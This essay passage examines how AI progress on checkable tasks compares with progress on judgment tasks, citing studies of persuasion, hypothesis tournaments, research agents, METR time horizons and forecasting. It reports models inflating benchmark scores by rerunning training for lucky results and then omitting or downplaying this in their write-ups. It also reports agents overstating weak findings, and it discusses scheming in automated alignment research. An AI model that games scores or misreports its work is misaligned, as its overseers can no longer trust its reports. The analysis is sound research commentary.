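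Attitudes are also an uncertain guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions, which raised signing by 19.7 percentage points in the second of two experiments. The factual strategy was the most effective at changing attitudes but the least effective at increasing signing. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the effects on attitudes and on signing correlated at 0.05, though with so few combinations the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Firmer evidence is that how much people felt they had learned closely tracked the effect on attitudes but not the effect on signing. Selecting replies by predicted attitude change might therefore do little for a campaign that needs signatures.

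Participants in the Science study had signed up for paid surveys, and in ordinary life few people may want to spend nine minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. The participants averaged seven turns although they could leave after two without losing their fee, which suggests that they were interested. If 5% of a population had such a conversation, the reward model's 2.3 points would move average opinion by about 0.12 points. A campaign could achieve the same shift without a reward model by raising participation from 5% to 6.6%.

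Audiences can also adapt. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a warning shown before the conversation gave some protection. A reward model trained on people who had seen no warning might be worse at predicting how warned people respond.

Search may help more where persuasion leads directly to an action the persuader can record, such as a donation. In a test with a £1 bonus that participants could give to Save the Children, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7. Four and a half months later, there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision, but the charity would already have had the money. An online fundraiser would also get a label from every conversation without paying for a survey, and could train a reward model on donations without checking what the AI had told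 donors.

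## Research: ideas and papers judged by models and by experts

Some research can be judged quickly because it aims to improve a number, such as the running time of a program or the test score of a trained model. A computer can measure that number after every attempt, so search can work much as it does in programming. In most research, though, somebody has to judge whether a question is worth asking and whether the evidence answers it, and that judgment may be unreliable until someone has spent months on the project.

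### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist applies test-time search to research that depends on judgment. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents built on Gemini models. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. One agent proposes hypotheses and another reviews them using web searches. A ranking agent then runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs through a simulated scientific debate and picking a winner each time. Other agents rewrite promising hypotheses and look for patterns in the wins and losses. The revised hypotheses enter the tournament and the process repeats.

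Each hypothesis gets an Elo rating from its wins and losses, as in chess. Under the usual formula, a hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons.

Gottweis and colleagues divided the system's work on 203 research goals into ten equal periods. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose from the first period to the last. On 15 harder goals set by seven biomedical experts, the system's hypotheses eventually earned higher ratings than those of other models and the experts' own best guesses. The ratings showed no sign of levelling off, and Gottweis and colleagues suggest that more computation could bring further gains.

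These curves show that the ranking agent has consistent preferences and that the system gets better at satisfying them, since later hypotheses would not keep beating earlier ones if the agent picked winners at random. But those preferences may not reflect scientific merit. An agent that favored detailed mechanisms and confident predictions could produce the same curve even if the later hypotheses were no more likely to be true. In Reddy and Karmakar's first programming experiment, the verifier's scores also kept rising while the true score collapsed. The co-scientist may be more exposed to this problem than ordinary best-of-N, since its agents revise hypotheses in response to the ranking agent's verdicts. Gottweis and colleagues note that the rating is not based on independent ground truth. It is also relative, so a hypothesis can be rated highly even if every hypothesis in the tournament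 is poor.

Outside the tournament, experts ranked the outputs of four systems for 11 of the 15 goals, without knowing which system produced each. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. But random rankings would average 2.5, and with only 11 goals they would produce an average of 2.36 or better nearly 40% of the time. The experts also gave the co-scientist the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Four other language models preferred its hypotheses too, though they may have the same preferences as the ranking agent.

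Laboratory experiments are much stronger evidence:

| Question | How candidates reached the laboratory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs that might treat a type of leukaemia | Oncologists chose 5 from the system's top 30 | 3 of 5 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence against that leukaemia | Experts chose 3 from the system's ranking | 1 of 3 clearly inhibited leukaemia cells |
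| Targets for treating liver scarring | Experts chose 3 top-ranked targets | Drugs for 2 of 3 reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |
| How certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species | The system's top-ranked hypothesis | Matched a finding that another group had not yet published |

Four of the eight single drugs for leukaemia had a clear effect on cells in a dish, which does not show that they would work as treatments. KIRA6, the only one of these without earlier evidence, affected one line of leukaemia cells at an eighteenth of the concentration needed to affect the non-cancerous control cells, but two of the other three leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control.

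The experiments show that the system can propose ideas worth testing. They provide little evidence on whether its ratings predict success, because every drug tested came from the top of a ranking and had then passed review by a human expert. Researchers would have to test low-rated hypotheses as well. If half of the high-rated drugs worked and a quarter of the low-rated ones did, they would need nearly 60 of each to detect the difference reliably. The same experiment with early and late hypotheses could show whether the extra computation had done anything besides raise the ratings.

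### Ratings before and after the work

Human experts also find it difficult to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In an earlier study in natural language processing (how computers handle human language), experts rated ideas from a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent above ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics.

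The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. Four or five of them reviewed each project, using criteria similar to those in the earlier study.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
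|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started well ahead of the human ideas on all four measures and finished behind. Their scores fell further, by a statistically significant margin on every measure. The human ideas' final lead is not significant when each project counts once. It is significant for the overall score, excitement and effectiveness when each review counts separately, but that analysis overstates the certainty because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

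A funder choosing between the two groups based on the proposals would have picked the AI ideas and gained nothing. Within each group, scores before and after execution were also only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. In the simple model described earlier, the correlation between scores before and after execution, r, determines the gain from best-of-N. At r = 0.1, choosing the best of 100 proposals would improve the expected result by only a quarter of a standard deviation.

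The true correlation may well be higher. With 24 projects, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of about 0.4, and noise in the reviews lowers the measured figure. The final scores are also judgments, made in less than an hour each, and a good idea can fail because it was carried out badly. The results are not a good measure of current models' ideas, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. The reviewers' weakness is less likely to be out of date. Professional researchers in the subject overrated one group of ideas by more than a point out of ten, and a better model could write proposals whose flaws are even harder to spot.

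Calibrating such reviewers would require about 300 known failures to confirm a 1% error rate. At 103 hours each, collecting these failures would take around 31,000 hours, or 15 years of full-time work, and the ideas that succeed would add to that.

### When there is a number to improve

Agents already do well at research that can be scored automatically. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at training small language models efficiently and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. People also get more done on such work with newer models. In a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned a model and had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about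 4.4 hours to reach the level that users of the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. METR could measure the result by timing the script, without anyone having to judge the quality of the research.

Inventing a new method is harder, even when the score is automatic. The research group Epoch AI tested this with InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to devise a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their work with a human-invented technique that neither model had seen, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). That technique uses feedback such as error messages, which explain why an attempt failed, while older methods learn only from a score for the whole attempt.

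On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong baseline, but it also made training much slower. Epoch AI reduced the figure to 15% by counting only the part of the method that was within the rules and comparing scores after similar training times. Owen's longer report puts Fable 5 at 2%.

Both models had made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Training involves chance, so some runs score higher than others even when the method is the same. If these differences have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. Choosing that run is best-of-N selection with a verifier that measures only luck. Both models wrote in their reasoning that the repetition would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described it as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its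 write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

The write-ups also gave long descriptions of new mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged the existing methods behind them. The machine check covered the test scores and training times, but people had to read the submissions and transcripts to decide whether a gain was real, whether it came from the method, and whether the method was new. Rerunning each winning method would have exposed the lucky scores fairly mechanically, but it would not have shown whether the method was new.

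The newer models' training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding it, but its account did not mention this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. For this task at least, an agent needed both to have the right idea and to get the details of the experiments right.

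### Papers graded by the people who knew the question

Kirgis and colleagues used no automatic score. The researchers behind two unpublished papers, both submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS, agreed to share their research questions. One concerned the personas of language models, and the other concerned TabPFN, a model for data in tables. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the open web. It could not look up the findings because they were unpublished. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper on each question as they would any conference submission.

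The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers. The overall grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, and the graders were confident in them. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small handmade or synthetic datasets. They presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model credit unspent.

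The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers is also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original set-up is less likely to explain them. More recent models may do better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models Epoch AI has tried on its own staff's work met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

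The problem behind these rejections was coverage, not a faulty verifier. No selection method could have found a good paper among the drafts. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and over dozens of rounds the reviews by the agents' own system never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews included many of the objections later made in the study. In response, the agents added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. The study doesn't show whether a hundred independent attempts would have included a good paper.

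It also doesn't tell us how good the AI reviewers were, because they had only weak papers to judge. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites work showing that model-written reviews focus on technical validity and cover novelty less than expert reviews do. A search that used such a reviewer to choose among papers would tend to favour competent work that adds little.

Ordinary peer review would have been a looser check than the original authors' grades. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A developer can exploit this by submitting many papers and announcing only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. An acceptance therefore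 means little unless the developer also reports the number of attempts. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, an earlier system, reported that they submitted three papers to a conference workshop and that one scored above the acceptance threshold.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies have far more data than these studies, because their researchers give agents work all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

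Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A computer can test that kind of code, so a task can be hard for an agent even when its result is easy to check.

OpenAI had explained its measurements in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). It used an "agentic classifier", a model that investigates what happened, to determine whether each task had succeeded, and counted only tasks for which it could find a true outcome. This is a sensible way to avoid guessing, but it probably removes many of the tasks whose success is a matter of judgment. If the November figures use the same method, they mostly describe the checkable part of research and depend on a fuzzy verifier for which the report gives no error rates.

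Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and neither rate changes. If the share of easy tasks grows from 10% to 65%, overall success rises from 24% to 46%. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, especially among tasks of similar length, and better models surely explain part of the improvement. But we can't separate the two effects using the success rate alone.

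People did much of the remaining work. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment, although they credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with helping to generate key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers' opinions in these interviews are the only part of the evidence that deals directly with judgment.

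### Experimental and conceptual work on AI safety

OpenAI gives safety as one reason for automating research. An automated researcher could also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith regards the title question as central to the field, since people may not be able to do the necessary work fast enough. His intermediate goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and he considers whether anyone could trust that AI's results.

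He distinguishes empirical alignment research from conceptual research. An empirical project might train a model to hide a bad habit and then test whether a monitoring method detects it. The researchers know what the habit is, so they can count how often the method finds it, and other groups can repeat the experiment. A conceptual project might ask which kinds of failure a company should prepare for, or whether good behaviour in tests is evidence about a system that could escape human control. No experiment or proof settles such a question directly, so people have to judge the arguments, and experts who have thought about them for years still disagree. A model trained to earn their approval could learn to write arguments they find convincing, as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment did with much simpler questions. METR has begun giving models tasks in evaluation design and philosophy,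 where graders face a similar difficulty.

Mistakes in capabilities research eventually show up in poor products or lost revenue, and the company can try again. But a mistaken belief that a powerful system is safe may go unnoticed until the system does serious harm. This is a reason to expect capabilities research to be easier to automate than alignment research, however much effort goes into both.

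Carlsmith nevertheless thinks there is a real chance of success, mainly because the conceptual work need not come first. If developers can automate empirical alignment research, they will have a great deal of labour for improving evaluation. Agents could use questions with known answers to test methods in which one AI helps people find faults in another's arguments. They could develop tools for examining a model's internal workings, so that people could judge both its conclusion and how it got there. They could also study whether honest work on checkable questions carries over to questions that nobody can check. Progress on any of these would make it safer to rely on AI for the conceptual problems later. Carlsmith also stresses ways the plan could fail, for instance if the models are scheming, that is, secretly pursuing their own aims and doing bad work on purpose.

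Automating alignment research may be dangerous even with well-meaning models. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that it could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments, because the research involves many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Developers might then release a misaligned system in good faith.

The studies of whole projects give this objection some support, because even empirical research depended heavily on judgment. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could run experiments, but they chose unsuitable data and drew conclusions that the results did not justify. The models in InnovationEval had a clear score to improve and still presented lucky runs as progress. A similar report on a safety method could lead a company to rely on a monitor that doesn't work.

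People were able to find these faults, which favours Carlsmith's view. Experts recognized the weak experiments, and Epoch AI's staff found the repeated runs by reading the transcripts. But they had only a few submissions to examine. An automated laboratory could produce thousands, and its developers would need to have many of the experiments repeated independently, including some that the AI reviewers had already approved.

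## Progress on checkable tasks compared with progress on judgment tasks

Gains can reach open-ended work through transfer as well as through search. Developers train a model on mathematics and code, where a program can check each attempt, and the model may then also get better at planning a study or judging an argument. Search needs a verifier every time someone uses the model, whereas transfer needs one only during training, and only for the training tasks.

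Transfer raises p, the chance in the ceiling formula that a single attempt is right, whereas search leaves p unchanged and tries to pick out the right attempts. Suppose a reviewer is three times as likely to accept a good proposal as a bad one. If 10% of a model's proposals are good, 25% of the accepted ones will be. If training on other tasks raises the share of good proposals to 40%, the share among accepted proposals rises to 67%, provided the new model's bad proposals are as easy for the reviewer to spot. A user without a reviewer also benefits, because a random proposal is now four times as likely to be good.

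Skills learned on checkable tasks could plausibly transfer to judgment tasks, because some habits are useful in both. A model that learns to check its steps in algebra, or to drop an approach that isn't working, could do the same when it plans an experiment. But a mathematics problem comes with a set goal, so practice on such problems may teach a model little about which goals are worth pursuing.

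### What mathematics training does elsewhere

Whether a model that improves at mathematics also improves at other tasks depends on how developers train it. Huan and colleagues compared models that had become better at mathematics with the models they were trained from in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). The tests covered science questions, coding, planning and logic, as well as tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Some models had also improved on these tasks, but others had become worse.

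To find out why, they trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The gains from reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, carried over well to other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate worked solutions, often made it lose general skills. It also changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning makes answers the model already produces more likely, whereas imitation pulls it towards another writer's style on every subject.

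*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) found that training on short worked solutions did little for general reasoning and sometimes harmed it. Training on long solutions that spelled out the reasoning improved it, as did reinforcement learning.

These experiments are evidence of transfer from one checkable task to another. The science and logic questions had stored answers, and a program can check many instructions, such as a word limit. Neither study tested whether mathematics training helps a model choose a research question. Somebody would have to judge the questions to test that, so researchers need a fuzzy verifier to measure transfer to judgment tasks, even though they don't need one to produce it.

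### METR's November update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, covers both checkable tasks and judgment tasks. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold each year. Results were weaker on tasks without clear, fast feedback.

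Two of the new tasks depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, in one task models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This second task tests a model as a verifier, and a model that misjudges philosophical arguments would be poorly suited to choosing among arguments about AI safety.

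The results on evaluation design are harder to interpret. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if the bar is lower than the standard METR's staff would require for an evaluation they would use. On that reading, models have improved noticeably within a year but have not yet designed a useful evaluation.

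Counting only useful outputs can hide such progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if every generation's ideas fall short of what a researcher would accept, it can feel as though nothing has changed, even when each generation comes closer. Suppose the quality of a model's designs follows a bell curve, a useful design has to be three standard deviations above the first generation's average, and each generation raises the average by half a standard deviation. Then 0.1% of designs would be useful in the first generation, 0.6% in the second and 2.3% in the third. A grader who read 20 designs from each of these generations would more likely than not find no useful ones. By the seventh generation, half of the designs would be useful.

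### How firm the coding trend is

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with allowance for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time.

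If METR's stronger testers took on the harder tasks, they would have finished them faster than a typical person, and the longest tasks would look shorter than they are. The estimated horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the true growth would be even faster than estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

AI time horizons can double at a steady rate even if ability grows in unequal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

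Comparing the speed of progress in two areas is risky. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer, so claims about exponential growth or stagnation partly reflect the choice of measure. METR measures software progress in hours of human work, but it judges evaluation design against a set standard. Models are further along in software, but without a common unit we can't tell how much faster they are improving there.

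### A delay or a lower plateau

In June 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord disputed Anthropic's claim that models are improving broadly. He expects progress on judgment tasks to follow a different curve, which levels off lower than the one for checkable tasks. If Anthropic is right, weak results on judgment tasks may reflect only a delay, and developers who wait will get good research judgment too, whereas on Ord's view waiting will not be enough.

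Judgment could plateau at a lower level because models learn it largely from human examples and approval, which provide little guidance beyond what people can recognize as good. A proof checker doesn't have this limit, since it can certify a proof that no person could have found. But transfer from checkable tasks could improve judgment without anyone having to recognize better judgment during training.

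Early data cannot easily settle the question. The table shows two invented curves for the share of judgment tasks that models do well. Both are S-shaped and almost identical at first, but one rises towards 100% and the other towards 40%.

| Year | Delayed, rising towards 100% | Lower plateau of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 4% |
| 2 | 12% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% |
| 4 | 50% | 29% |
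| 5 | 73% | 35% |
| 6 | 88% | 38% |

Telling the curves apart reliably in year 2 would take about 2,000 graded tasks, even if we knew their exact shapes. Two years later, a few dozen would be enough. If models are still near the bar on evaluation design, they are in the part of the curve where the two views predict nearly the same results. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

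Companies' internal data offer some support for two different curves, though they don't isolate judgment. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons measured inside OpenAI and Google with estimates on METR's scale, which Naam derived from an index of general benchmark results. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 33-fold gap were constant, OpenAI's internal horizon would lag the estimates by about 18 months at METR's rate of growth. But Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts, so the gap was widening.

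Four months is a short period for a trend, and the two sides of the comparison measure different work. The estimates on METR's scale are extrapolated. OpenAI's figures come from tasks that employees chose to delegate, and a model graded the results as successes or failures. Real tasks can also be harder for reasons other than judgment. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) wrote that its tasks were self-contained, whereas most human projects lasting months require collaboration. None of METR's tasks involved a multi-turn conversation with a person. An agent with sound judgment may therefore fail at a company task because a colleague never mentioned an important fact.

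### Cheap practice

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in June 2026 that how easily a model can practise a task repeatedly matters as much as whether its results can be checked. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had earlier set out similar conditions in a post quoted by Willison (2025). To practise a task, a model must be able to start again, make many attempts and be rewarded for the good ones.

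Competition mathematics meets all three conditions, while running a company meets at most one. Profits provide a reward of sorts, but nobody can restart the year and try another strategy. Persuasion lies in between. Each conversation in the Science study took a participant about ten minutes, so collecting one for each of the about 80 million formal statements AlphaProof trained on would take more than 1,500 years of non-stop conversation.

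This could explain why models struggle with some tasks that have clear outcomes. In 2025, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Checking whether an agent has changed a setting is often easy, but websites are slow to practise on and difficult to reset. In Epoch AI's research test, models also had an automatic score but failed to invent a method as good as the human one, and each attempt required training a language model.

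The explanation is difficult to test on existing data. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, another LessWrong post, used agent transcripts to test several explanations for why agents are much stronger at some tasks than others. It found little or no support for any of them and mostly attributes this to limits of the method and data. METR's original tasks were fairly easy to verify, so they show little about what happens when verification is hard.

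Patel has also questioned whether practice on one task transfers to others. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he noted that AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this advance training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do. The spending suggests that the companies didn't expect coding practice alone to teach these skills. It is weaker evidence about judgment, because a model could have good general judgment and still benefit from practice with Excel.

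Targeted practice can also make benchmarks misleading. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested in an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that researchers take ideas for training tasks from the evaluations they want to do well on. Combined with weak generalization, this could explain why models do better on evaluations than in real use. The software maintainers saw such a gap when they rejected much of the code that had passed its tests, though poor tests alone could produce it.

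### Forecasting as a middle case

Forecasting requires judgment, but the answer can be checked later. Someone who estimates the chance that a law will pass by August must decide which evidence matters and how much weight to give it. No proof or test can confirm the estimate in advance, but the outcome is known by September.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments that compare professional forecasters with bots. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professionals outscored a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question.

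For a yes-or-no question, the difference in points is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome to the bots' probability for it. A 20-point lead therefore means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher, such as 61% where the bots gave 50%. With a 1-point lead, the figures would be 50.5% and 50%.

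A single outcome is still weak evidence of who judged better. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, the professionals say 80% and the bots say 65%. The professionals score 21 points ahead of the bots if it happens and 56 behind if it doesn't. They are ahead by about 5 points on average, but one time in five the worse forecast scores higher. Forecasting skill can still be measured because a season provides many questions that resolve within months.

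If the best bots matched professionals over many such questions, it would show that AI performance doesn't always level off below that of professionals on tasks that require judgment. That would count against a broad version of Ord's view, but less against a version limited to tasks with no clear outcome. Forecasting also allows the easily repeated practice that Patel emphasizes. Developers can train a model on thousands of past questions, provided they keep out information from after the forecast date. They can't replay history to see where a different decision would have led, but they don't need to, because a forecast rarely changes the event.

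We could not tell from higher scores alone how the bots had improved. Better general reasoning could have transferred to forecasting, developers could have trained models directly on forecasting, or the bots could have become better at finding recent news. The mix of questions also differs from season to season, and a set that rewards quick access to public information would favour the bots.

A system can also average forecasts, an advantage that most judgment tasks lack. If five runs of a model give probabilities of 50%, 60%, 60%, 65% and 75%, their average of 62% is a usable answer. Some of the errors cancel out, and no verifier has to choose the best run. Five research proposals can't be averaged, so someone would still have to pick one.

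### Separating the causes

A coding agent can write a function, run it, read the error message and try again many times within what a benchmark counts as one attempt. An agent designing an evaluation has no similar way to find out whether METR's staff would want to use it. Higher scores in coding may therefore come partly from better training and partly from a search that the evaluation task doesn't allow. To separate the two, researchers could give successive models the same coding tasks with and without permission to run code. If most of the progress disappeared when models couldn't run code, we should attribute more of it to search and expect less of it in work without such feedback.

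The choice of tasks can change a trend too. If developers train models on work similar to the benchmark, scores will rise faster on the benchmark than on other tasks. If evaluators keep adding harder judgment tasks but leave the coding tasks unchanged, judgment will appear to stagnate. A fixed set of private tasks in both areas would avoid these distortions, at least until models reached the maximum score.

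Judgment scores can also change because graders' standards change. Researchers who use strong models every day may come to expect more from a design, so an output that would have impressed them in 2025 looks ordinary in 2026. More polished writing could have the opposite effect and raise the scores of weak ideas. Graders could control for changing standards by rating old and new outputs together without knowing the dates. To limit the influence of polish, they could have someone rewrite all the designs in the same plain style first.

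Even a perfectly measured trend would not show that practice in mathematics or coding had improved judgment, because successive models also differ in size, data and many other respects. A direct test would start with two copies of one model and train one on checkable problems and the other on ordinary text for the same length of time. Experts would then grade evaluations designed by both models, without knowing which model had produced each design. To reliably detect a rise from 30% acceptable designs to 40%, they would need to grade about 350 designs from each model, which would take 350 hours at half an hour per design. The test would still measure only whether experts approved of more designs, not whether the evaluations worked.
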